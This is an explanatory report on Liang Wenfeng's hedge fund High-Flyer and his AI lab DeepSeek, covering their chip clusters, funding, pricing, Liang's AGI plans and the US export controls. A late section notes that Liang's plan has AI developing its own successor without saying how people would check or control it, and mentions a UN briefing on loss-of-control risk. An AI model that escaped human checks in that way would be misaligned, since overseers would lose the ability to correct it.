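# Liang Wenfeng, High-Flyer and DeepSeek: leadership and access to chips

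## How High-Flyer's profits and chips became DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, born in Guangdong province in 1985, is a Chinese engineer and investor. He co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. In 2023 he founded the AI lab DeepSeek, which he still runs. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek and supplied the lab's chips in its early years, including while DeepSeek was building R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025.

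GPUs, also called cards or chips, are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia makes most of those discussed here. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Compute is a lab's total computing capacity for both. Liang's stated goal is AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A lab that releases open weights publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Export controls are the US rules that ban or require a license for the sale to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them.

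### From machine vision to machine trading

Liang studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and stayed on for a master's degree. His 2010 thesis, in machine vision, presented an algorithm for following a moving object with a cheap pan-tilt-zoom camera. He and two classmates had started trading Chinese stocks in 2008, according to Bloomberg's January 2025 profile, *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund*. Unlike most founders of Chinese quantitative funds, they had not worked at American or European firms first. They tried discretionary trading and arbitrage before settling on a fully systematic approach in 2015.

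The founders set up High-Flyer in 2015, and in February 2016 they incorporated the Ningbo partnership that trades under the High-Flyer name. Sources give either year as the founding date.

The fund's first model used price and volume data to predict returns. High-Flyer adopted machine learning in 2016 and that October took its first trading positions chosen by a deep-learning model, a neural network with many layers. By 2018 the founders had built machine learning into the products they sold. The fund's chief executive, Simon Lu, said in 2020 that it let them find new predictive signals and non-linear links between them. A High-Flyer marketing brochure from the same year claimed that the flagship product had beaten its benchmark, the CSI 500 index, by a combined 120 percentage points over three years. Investors put in large sums, and Bloomberg puts the fund's assets at more than 90 billion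 yuan in 2021. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) gives 100 billion.

### Ten thousand cards

于's article is the first of two long interviews that Liang gave to Waves (暗涌), a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, and is the main source for how High-Flyer acquired its chips. Liang said the company grew gradually from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019, and finally 10,000. High-Flyer kept its machines in a commercial data centre until it had a few hundred cards, then outgrew what such centres could offer and built its own server room.

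Two clusters account for most of the total. High-Flyer founded an AI company in 2019 and built Fire-Flyer I, with 1,100 GPUs, for about 200 million yuan. Two years later, it built Fire-Flyer II, with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 data-centre chips, for 1 billion yuan, or roughly 100,000 yuan per chip with everything included. It bought the A100s before the US barred sales of such chips to China. Yu cites a Chinese business magazine as counting at most five companies in the country with more than 10,000 GPUs in 2023.

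Liang told Yu that for investing alone "just a few cards would be enough", and that High-Flyer wanted the cluster out of "curiosity about the boundaries of AI capabilities". He compared it to a piano in the home of a family that can afford one and has people eager to play. He also said that after OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, it was clear that progress would take a great deal of compute.

Liang's explanation calls for some caution, because he gave it two years after the purchase, as a founder hiring for a new lab. 于 asked him about the suspicion that quantitative funds talk up AI to attract clients, and Liang answered that High-Flyer no longer raised much money from the public. His ambition, at least, seems to predate the sales pitch. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) relays a *Financial Times* interview with one of Liang's business partners, who remembered a "very nerdy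 guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models. The partner had not taken him seriously.

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024), which Liang co-authored, explains how the team built Fire-Flyer II and why it was cheap. Nvidia sells a ready-made server, the DGX-A100, in which eight A100s exchange data over fast direct links and share nine network cards. High-Flyer instead bought the plainer A100 that plugs into a standard PCIe slot, and put eight of them in a server with a single network card. Each GPU ran matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that dominates training, at about 83% of the DGX version's speed, and each server cost 60% as much. The network needed 122 switches, while a DGX cluster of that size would have needed 1,320. The whole cluster cost about half as much as its DGX equivalent and used 40% less energy.

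The cheaper design slowed communication between GPUs. When many GPUs train one model, each works on its own slice of the data, and at every step they must add up their corrections to the model before going on. With one network card per eight GPUs and no direct links between GPUs, this addition became the bottleneck. Nvidia's standard software moved 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes a second between servers. The team wrote a replacement, HFReduce, which copies the corrections into the server's ordinary memory, sums them on the CPU and then swaps totals with other servers. It reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second. Several dozen in-house developers worked on the cluster's software, and DeepSeek inherited both the cards and their habit of getting the most out of second-best hardware.

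An and colleagues also wrote that they did not design the machine for large language models. In 2021 many popular models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the plain A100 was good enough for them. The engineers added direct links between pairs of cards only when language models took off. So Liang saw early that he would want a lot of compute but was less clear about what he would use it for, which fits his own talk of curiosity. The paper's acknowledgments are about as direct a record as exists of the fund's hardware becoming the lab's. They thank staff of both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, and state that the cluster now trains DeepSeek's language models.

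### A shrinking fund and a new lab

High-Flyer's peak ended later that year. In December 2021, after record losses at some of its funds, the firm told investors that its AI had mistimed trades and performed poorly when stocks were volatile. "We feel deeply guilty," it wrote. It stopped taking new money and said it would shrink. Three months later, its head of marketing advised clients who could not bear volatility to withdraw, which Bloomberg called highly unusual. In 2024 the firm wound down its market-neutral products, which bet on some stocks and against others, and kept only funds that profit when their stocks rise. By January 2025 it managed around 60 billion yuan.

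Liang started DeepSeek in the middle of this decline. High-Flyer announced on 11 April 2023 that it would build large models, and in May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. The company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research, was incorporated that July. Accounts differ on the founding month mostly because they count different events as the founding.

The lab's money came from High-Flyer's research budget. In the May interview, Liang called the fund "one of our funders" and described the budget as adequate, but gave no figure. He said High-Flyer also gave hundreds of millions of yuan to charity each year and could redirect some of that if necessary. He had talked to venture capitalists too, but found that they wanted a quick route to a product and an exit, which did not suit a lab that put research first. He already had the cluster and a team of engineers,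 some of whom High-Flyer lent to the lab until it could hire enough of its own.

The fund has since recovered. Its products returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, compared with 30.5% for Chinese quantitative funds overall, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). It ranked second among those managing more than 10 billion yuan, though the ranking included only products whose managers share their data. By then, High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan. Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund, estimated that it could have earned more than $700 million in fees for the year, assuming it charged a 1% management fee and took a fifth of the profits.

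That windfall came too late to explain DeepSeek's success. High-Flyer built the cluster with earlier profits, buying the A100s in 2021, its best year for assets. The fund was smaller by the time it supported DeepSeek's work on R1, which was released in January 2025, when the fund had made almost none of the 56.6% gain.

### Outside money without outside votes

Until 2026 DeepSeek had no significant outside shareholders, and Liang held a majority of both the fund and the lab. In June of that year, DeepSeek closed its first external funding round. Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, reported that it raised around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion, and that Liang was the largest investor, putting in some 20 billion yuan of his own money. The internet company Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion,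 according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). NetEase, JD.com and two investment firms added roughly 3 billion each.

Nearly all the outside investors bought a financial stake in DeepSeek but no say in running it. Their money went into a limited partnership, in which limited partners supply the capital and a general partner makes the decisions. Liang owns 99% of the general partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce. 投资界's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026) reports that investors had to agree not to sell for five years and that outsiders got only about 7% of DeepSeek. The company later set up a share plan for employees.

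China's national AI industry fund was the only investor that did not have to invest through Liang's partnership. It put about 980 million yuan directly into DeepSeek (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*), which buys about 0.25% of the company at the round's valuation. The exemption reflects the fund's standing, but its stake is too small to outvote other shareholders.

The second round followed within months and was twice as large. DeepSeek initially sought 50 billion yuan, raised the target twice, and by late October had commitments of about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) calls the round the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI firm. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amounts, which come from press reports, but company registration records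 from November confirm the structure. Thirty-one new partners, led by Tencent and CATL with equal shares, hold their interest through a second partnership, which owns about 17.3% of DeepSeek. As in the first round, Chengce is the general partner and the investors have no votes.

IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang held about 67.42% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, after this round. Based on the number of new shares in the registration records, he held roughly 82% beforehand if he took none of them. His remaining stake is still a commanding majority, and his control of Chengce also lets him make decisions about the partnerships' shares.

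The second round also brought in much more state capital. State-owned investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied 27% of the money, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. Their stake is a little under 5% of the company and carries no votes. Liang's best-known contacts with the country's leaders came before this round. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, he joined experts from technology, education and other fields at a closed-door symposium in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang heard opinions on the draft of the government's annual work report. Bloomberg described footage of Liang speaking across the table from Li. On 17 February, Liang was among the entrepreneurs at a symposium on private enterprise that President Xi Jinping held in Beijing. Such invitations show official recognition more than any formal role. On paper, the state is a small investor in a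 company that Liang controls, though this doesn't rule out informal influence, which a share register would not record.

### The planned listing

DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. In June 2026 the exchange issued guidance for developers of large AI models. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) explains that under the relevant standard a company needs neither profits nor large revenue if its technology is strong and at least one of its models is widely used. DeepSeek has since hired the broker CITIC Securities, whose investment arm also bought into the second funding round. In September it hired a chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, from the venture firm Hillhouse.

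The press has reported that DeepSeek will file its prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. That schedule looks tight. Chinese rules require a broker to formally coach a company for a period before it can apply, and in early September CITIC was still doing due diligence and had not signed the coaching agreement, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026).

Liang had earlier said that he was in no hurry to list. He seems to have changed his mind at least partly to keep staff. While DeepSeek took no outside money, its employees' share options had no market price, and richer companies recruited its researchers. Luo Fuli, a core contributor to DeepSeek's V3 model, left for Xiaomi, and Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, went to ByteDance. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that Liang wants to use the listing's proceeds for better equity incentives for his key researchers,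 according to 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026).

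## What Liang says about AGI, open weights and running a lab

Liang gives few interviews, and outsiders know his views mostly from three long conversations. Two are on-the-record interviews with Waves, from May 2023 and July 2024. The third is a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, which became public through a leak that DeepSeek has not confirmed.

### The interviews and the transcript

The journalist Lily Yu (于丽丽) conducted both Waves interviews. The second, *Uncovering DeepSeek* (Yu, 2024), appeared after DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. It covers AGI, open weights and management in more depth than the first.

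The investors met Liang online on 20 May 2026, shortly before DeepSeek closed its first funding round. He spoke for about two and a half hours, then took questions for about an hour. News of the meeting got out within weeks. On 18 June, Liu (2026) wrote about the "four-hour meeting" in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, and a source told Jiang and Chen that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI. On the evening of 22 July, the outlet that had run Liu's story, called elsewhere, published 52 remarks gathered from several sources. A 42-page PDF of the whole meeting spread through Chinese social media the same night.

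The PDF has obvious weaknesses, which 姚 (2026) describes in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*. Speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI tool tidied it, without marking who was speaking. According to a note in the file, some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 searched for the original audio and found no public copy. Some errors are easy to spot. One investor apparently asks about a coding agent reaching the level of "MILES/office", and Momentum Works, a consultancy that translated the questions and answers, takes "MILES" to be a DeepSeek training framework. The software more likely mistranscribed Mythos and Opus, two models from the American lab Anthropic, since the question is about catching up.

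姚 also points out that a text that sounds so much like Liang is easy to believe and would be easy to fake. Still, the case for its authenticity is fairly strong. Liu, Jiang and Chen had described the meeting a month before the leak. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed the content. Fortune (2026) also carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him. Talks resumed in August. The transcript is probably a good guide to his arguments but less reliable for individual figures and names.

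### The staircase to AGI

In 2024 Liang told Yu that AGI might take two, five or ten years, and that even people inside DeepSeek disagreed about how to reach it. The lab was betting on three areas: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), and natural language. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go, because a program can check its own answers and so teach itself.

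By May 2026 Liang had a sequence of steps that he called a staircase, starting with language models. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The step for 2026 is agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. Each step depends on the one before: agents need chain-of-thought reasoning, which in turn needs a language model (凤凰网科技, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）*, 2026).

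The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training has finished. Liang thinks the lack of it is the main thing holding agents back. He thinks AI cannot yet replace staff because a user has to give it all the relevant background for each task, which is nearly impossible, whereas a new employee learns how a company works over months. He expects an AI that could learn this way to be able to do almost everything people do, including research on its own successor. He calls this stage a singularity but expects it to be gradual, with no single critical moment, though progress could speed up as AI took over more of the research.

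Liang told the investors that most people's needs are physical, so AI will eventually have to do housework and look after the elderly. He puts robots last because building them by hand now would be exhausting, while an AI that can do research could take on much of the work. The same reasoning affects what DeepSeek builds today. According to Momentum Works's translation, Liang wants the next model to be useful to DeepSeek's own developers first and to everyone else second, because he considers this the fastest route to AGI.

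Liang admitted that a central part of the plan is unsolved. He said that nobody in the world has found a method for continual learning that really works, and that none of DeepSeek's promising ideas has worked yet. He was relaxed about this because the search needs many people thinking and very few chips. He compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into. Continuing the search therefore costs little, but investors have no way of judging how long it will take.

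The work DeepSeek can plan is much less speculative. In the same session, Liang said about half of the company's core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing high-quality examples for models to learn from. The lab has also put a lot of engineering into agents. In September 2026, 鉅亨網 reported on a paper by Liang and more than 130 co-authors about DSec, DeepSeek's system for training and testing agents. DSec runs about three million sandboxes a day, which are isolated computing environments where agents can practise.

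Liang said DeepSeek will not work on video generation or 3D, which he considers good business but irrelevant to how intelligent a model can become. At least for now, he also rules out world models, which simulate how an environment changes. He treats multimodality, one of his three bets in 2024, as a product component. He also considers hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods, a product problem that is worth fixing but not a priority.

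Liang may already be relaxing the last stage of this order. 鉅亨網 relayed Chinese media reports that he had started recruiting for embodied AI, the field that covers robots, in mid-November 2026, although continual learning was supposed to come first. The hiring could be early preparation, but it doesn't fit well with his argument that robots would be much easier to build later.

### The case for open weights

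Liang defended publishing models by telling Yu in 2024 that closed models provide only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He argued that the lasting advantage is the team, which builds up know-how and a culture that can produce new ideas, neither of which a competitor can download. In his view, publishing also helps attract researchers, because they take pride in seeing others build on their work. He described open source as more a cultural act than a commercial one, and said DeepSeek lost nothing by it.

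Liang also argues in the transcript that AI could eventually account for a tenth of GDP, and that a company that tried to keep so much for itself would not survive. He therefore prefers to give up some profit for a better chance of reaching AGI. He calls this restraint, which Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, identifies as the theme of the whole meeting. It covers open weights, low prices and the decision not to chase users. Liang said that DeepSeek would probably publish even its strongest model, and that the published weights are the same ones it runs for its own customers.

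The weak point is the word "temporary", because a lead of a year can be worth a great deal if customers sign long contracts during it. The kuber.studio blog post *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* makes this objection, noting that businesses sign multi-year deals so that they can stop comparing suppliers. It also finds a conflict with the staircase. Liang says that only cost, time and user experience will separate AI companies in the end, which suggests that models will become interchangeable. But a model that spent two months learning how one company works would be very hard to replace. If DeepSeek achieves continual learning in that form, it will have created the lock-in that Liang plays down when he argues for openness. The post concedes that a model could also improve for everyone at once without storing anything about particular customers, which would mostly remove the conflict.

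Relying on the team is risky because people can leave, as some already had for Xiaomi and ByteDance. Liang seems well aware of this. In the transcript he calls a stable team possibly the company's only core interest, and says that if it holds together he will certainly achieve AGI. Liu reported that DeepSeek's strictest condition for investors was that they must not poach its staff. Publishing weights may give away little, as Liang says, but the team he relies on instead is hard to keep together.

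### Ten months to pay for the hardware

DeepSeek earns nothing when a company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. It charges for use of its API, which lets other software send requests to models on DeepSeek's servers. In 2024 Liang said that the lab's price left a small margin above cost. At the time, V2 cost one yuan per million tokens, or word fragments, which Yu put at about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

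Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek's rule is to set prices so that newly bought equipment pays for itself in about ten months, and that an Nvidia card can be written off over five years. Five years is six times ten months, which is presumably why he speaks of a "six-fold profit". Strictly, a server that earned at that rate for five years would bring in six times its purchase price, for a profit of five times that price. This calculation ignores running costs and assumes that prices hold for all five years, which is unlikely given how often DeepSeek cuts them.

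The rule also protects DeepSeek's income from competitors that run its open weights. If DeepSeek aimed for a hundred-fold profit, Liang explained, another company could run the same weights, settle for twenty-fold and undercut it. At six-fold, he thinks a rival would have no profit left, because firms such as Alibaba and Tencent lack DeepSeek's optimisations and face costs several times higher. The protection depends on the size of that cost gap. A host whose costs were six times DeepSeek's would need all 60 months to recover the cost of its equipment, but one whose costs were three times DeepSeek's would need 30 and could still make money. The protection would also weaken as other companies got better at running DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek wants them to do.

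When someone watching the meeting commented that a ten-month payback was too profitable, Liang agreed that there was room to cut the price. But he saw little point in doing so, because everyone could already afford the service and a lower price would barely increase use. A higher price would barely reduce use either, so by his own account DeepSeek is giving up revenue. He also said that the lab had priced one model high for fear of too much demand, and that employees cheered in the company chat when it cut the price to a quarter.

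DeepSeek's own figures suggest how large a "reasonable profit" can be. In early 2025 it published a calculation for one day of use, with theoretical income of $562,027 and a margin of 545% over cost. Much of the use was free, and the income figure is what DeepSeek would have received if it had billed for all of it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* mistakenly presents the figure as money the lab earned. This margin means that income is about 6.5 times cost, which implies a cost of roughly $87,000 for the day. The ratio is close to the six-fold return in the transcript, although the two calculations may not count the same costs.

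DeepSeek's actual income was far lower. The Information reported that the company took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That implies 2025 revenue of about $7 million, or $19,000 a day, around 3% of the theoretical figure. The 2026 average, about $330,000 a day, was still below that figure.

So the 545% figure describes how cheaply DeepSeek can run a model. The company as a whole was still spending more than it earned, and Liang told investors that it would need about $1 billion of revenue to return to positive cash flow. A six-fold return is very high for servers alone and hard to reconcile with a "small margin". It looks more reasonable if it also has to help pay for research and free use, which the payback rule leaves out.

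### Free time and no targets

Liang describes DeepSeek's researchers as ordinary people. When Yu mentioned Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's remark that the lab had hired mysterious geniuses, Liang replied that they were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. He said he hired for passion and curiosity, and that the best people came because DeepSeek worked on the hardest problems.

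Multi-head latent attention, one of the inventions that made V2 cheap, is an example of Liang's favourite kind of success. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to relate each word to the words before it, which requires keeping a record of those earlier words in memory. A young researcher who had been reviewing the evolution of attention designs as a side interest thought of a way to compress the record. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. The result needed only 5–13% of the memory of the usual design, leaving room to serve more users on the same chips, which contributed directly to the low prices.

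The lab tries to leave room for more such ideas. In 2024 Liang said anyone could use the training cluster without approval, and that management added people and chips once an idea showed promise. According to the transcript, assigned work should take no more than half of an employee's time. Nobody sets performance targets, and people rarely work overtime. Liang thinks research needs a relaxed atmosphere, and DeepSeek can maintain one because it turns down so many projects. He says his authority rests on consensus and that an unwritten vision unites the company.

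All of this is Liang's own description, and the second time he gave it, he was trying to raise money from his audience. Parts of it are hard to reconcile. Researchers who label data all day are probably not following their curiosity, unless the labelling fits into the assigned half. Because Liang holds a large majority of the shares, he can also seek consensus knowing that he can decide alone if it fails. The company is also changing as it grows. In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek had no hierarchy or separate departments. In the transcript he accepts that some departments need a fairly strict hierarchy, and says that the company has begun to introduce one because too much would otherwise stall.

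### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Liang kept his main commitments over two years in which DeepSeek became famous. He promised in 2024 that it would not switch to closed models, and he repeated the case for openness when speaking to investors, who might well have preferred secrecy. He still puts AGI before products, and he called both the consumer and business services by-products of that work. He said that at one point the company had not even wanted to maintain its public chatbot, but people kept using it.

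The biggest change is in Liang's approach to funding. In 2024 he had no plans to raise money, but two years later he was raising it from outside investors. He said this was partly because the share options that came with the funding would help keep his staff.

In 2024 Liang was happy for other companies to build applications on DeepSeek's models, and he called cloud services a sideline. In the transcript he wants to put everything into a general-purpose agent, beginning with coding, and hopes for a few hundred million dollars in revenue from business customers in 2026. At the average rate for the first seven months, revenue would be only about $120 million over a full year, so he needed growth to continue. He said DeepSeek could live on API sales alone if technical progress stopped. When an investor suggested Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, as a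 model, Liang rejected the comparison because DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, has to make money. He added that the government would not give him "a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking that remark literally, given the Communist Party's power over any Chinese company.

姚 sees the transcript as the point where Liang's ideals began to be judged in financial terms, and warns that if results disappoint, people may soon read his restraint as an inability to sell and his lack of targets as poor management. Changes since the meeting suggest that Liang feels some of this pressure. 豹变 reported in November that he had gone from concentrating on models to looking at one outside project after another. 李 (2026), in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, described both DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Kimi as changing their approach.

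### Silence on the dangers of AGI

ChinaTalk noted that nobody raised the possible dangers of AGI during the investor meeting, which lasted nearly four hours. Liang seemed to regard the pursuit of AGI as worthwhile in itself. When it introduced its translation of the 2024 interview, ChinaTalk had similarly observed that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity about AGI but not safety or the stakes for humanity.

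Liang's plan depends on AI that can develop its own successor. At the investor meeting, he discussed this step only as a way to speed up research and did not ask how people would check or control the result. Investors mostly want to hear about returns, so the meeting is a poor guide to his views on risk, but the omission is still notable given his plan. He may have thought about the question elsewhere, but he has not published an answer.

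Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, relayed a Reuters report that DeepSeek would join OpenAI and Anthropic in briefing the UN Security Council. The council met on 23 September, and its topics included the risk that people could lose control of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The invitation shows that diplomats wanted to hear from DeepSeek about this risk, but Liang's own views on it remain unknown.

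## Why DeepSeek says it lacks chips and not money

In July 2024 Yu asked Liang whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. Liang said it had no short-term plans to, because money had never been the problem: "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek at the time. Two years later Liang was raising tens of billions of yuan, and he still told investors that the lab was short of chips.

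He also told Yu that a Chinese lab might need four times as much compute as an American one to get the same result. He estimated that the best Chinese model structures and training methods were half as efficient as the best in the world, so they needed twice the compute. Chinese labs might also be half as efficient in their use of data, which would double the compute again.

Liang offered these as rough guesses and did not explain how he had measured them. The gaps are in method, so better research can close them, and he said DeepSeek was trying to do that. Until it succeeds, it has to make up the difference with more chips, which the export controls restrict. By 2026 he was more confident. In Momentum Works's translation of the leaked investor meeting, he says that DeepSeek's costs should be lower than those of American labs, and that those labs have never had to economise.

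### Which chips the US rules closed off

In October 2022 the US banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. The rule applied to chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower links. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis noted in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that the H800 computes as fast as the H100. Slow links hinder training, but DeepSeek's engineers had already learned to work around them on Fire-Flyer II.

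A second rule, in October 2023, dropped the link-speed test and restricted chips mainly by computing power, which blocked the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has only about 15% of the H100's computing speed, but more memory and faster access to it. This makes it poor for training but good for inference, where a chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

The US began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, which halted sales, and lifted the ban that July. Most people in the industry then estimated China's supply at 300,000 to 400,000 H20s, though some guesses reached a million, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. In 2026 the US also allowed sales of the H200, a stronger version of the H100, in return for 25% of the proceeds. It still bars sales of Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin. China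 Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) says US conditions have slowed H200 shipments and Beijing is reportedly reluctant to buy the chips.

None of these rules took away chips that a Chinese company already owned. High-Flyer had bought its A100s in 2021, before the controls, and DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until late 2023. Patel and colleagues consider this lag in the controls the main reason DeepSeek had such a large cluster.

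### What V3 and R1 cost to train

DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so training and running it takes much less computation than if it used them all. The lab trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip time for each stage of training and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. A later version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), does the same for R1.

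| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

V3 alone took 2.788 million hours and cost $5.576 million. Spread over 2,048 chips, that is 1,361 hours each, or about 57 days.

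The reported hours are believable because they imply a normal speed for a large training run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. To finish in the reported time, each H800 had to average about 340 trillion operations a second, around a third of its rated speed at standard precision. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas and estimated a similar 2.5 million hours. It put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing.

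The $5.6 million figure is a fair price for one successful training run but a small part of what V3 cost to develop. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and treats the chips as rented, although DeepSeek had its own cluster. Patel and colleagues compared it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

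The first version of the R1 paper gave no compute figure, and Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many GPUs it had. The figure that later appeared was small. DeepSeek had used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and another 80 hours on R1. This omits the hours it had spent earlier on A100s, testing its methods on a smaller model.

These costs partly support Liang's 2024 remark. A lab backed by a hedge fund could easily pay $6 million for a training run. The number of chips mattered more, since it limited how large a model DeepSeek could train and how many ideas it could test.

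### How many chips DeepSeek has

DeepSeek has never published a full count of its chips. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that it had access to about 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800, H200 and H20. They put the H800s and H100s at around 10,000 each, with H20s, some still on order, making up the rest. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them for trading as well as AI. Patel and colleagues estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

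These numbers come from SemiAnalysis's model of the chip market, not a DeepSeek document. ChinaTalk called 50,000 Patel's "best guess" when it published its translation of Yu's interview. The 10,000 H100s are the hardest part to explain, because the US barred sales of that chip to China just as it was reaching the market. The stock was also less powerful than the total of 50,000 suggests. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s at 15% of an H100's speed, the whole stock had the raw computing speed of about 24,500 H100s.

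According to the leaked transcript, Liang said in May 2026 that DeepSeek had about 20,000 H-class cards and that most had only recently arrived. If he was leaving out the H20s, the total matches SemiAnalysis's 20,000 H800s and H100s, but DeepSeek should have had those for more than a year. SemiAnalysis may have overestimated the earlier stock, Liang may have been counting something narrower, perhaps only the cards that DeepSeek itself owned, or the transcript may have the number wrong.

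In the same meeting he set a target of 20 billion yuan for buying compute and said the money would be hard to spend. He estimated that the compute available was about one-twentieth of the US level and that China was six months to two years behind. In 2024 he had told Yu that the real difference was between original work and imitation, not a number of years.

Liang also said DeepSeek could not yet attempt a model as large as the biggest American ones. According to the transcript, those have about 800 billion active parameters, while Chinese models have a few dozen billion. He said a lab would need around 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s to train a model of the American size.

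American labs do not publish these sizes, but the estimate is reasonable if the 800 billion figure is right. Such a model would have almost 22 times as many active parameters as V3. Training it on the same data in the same 57 days would take about 44,000 H800s. A GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H800, but a frontier lab would use far more data. Serving the model would also take a lot of compute, since the work for each token grows with the number of active parameters.

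### What Huawei can supply

The Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 AI chip, is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. ChinaTalk reports from the transcript that Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. Liang estimated that four Ascends equal one Nvidia chip. At that ratio, DeepSeek's allocation equals about 4,000 Nvidia chips, or 8% of the 50,000 he said one frontier training run needs.

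If each of the 20,000 H-class cards does about 40% of the work of a GB300, together they equal another 8,000 GB300s. DeepSeek would then have around a quarter of the chips needed for one such run, and only if it stopped serving users and running experiments.

Money cannot quickly raise Huawei's chip output. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, which runs on Huawei chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

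DeepSeek's prices have reflected this shortage. When it released V4 in April 2026, it charged $3.48 per million output tokens for the larger model, V4-Pro, and $0.28 for the smaller V4-Flash. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut the price of V4-Pro later in the year as Huawei made more Ascend 950s. Since the planned cut was tied to chip production, DeepSeek probably had more demand than its chips could serve.

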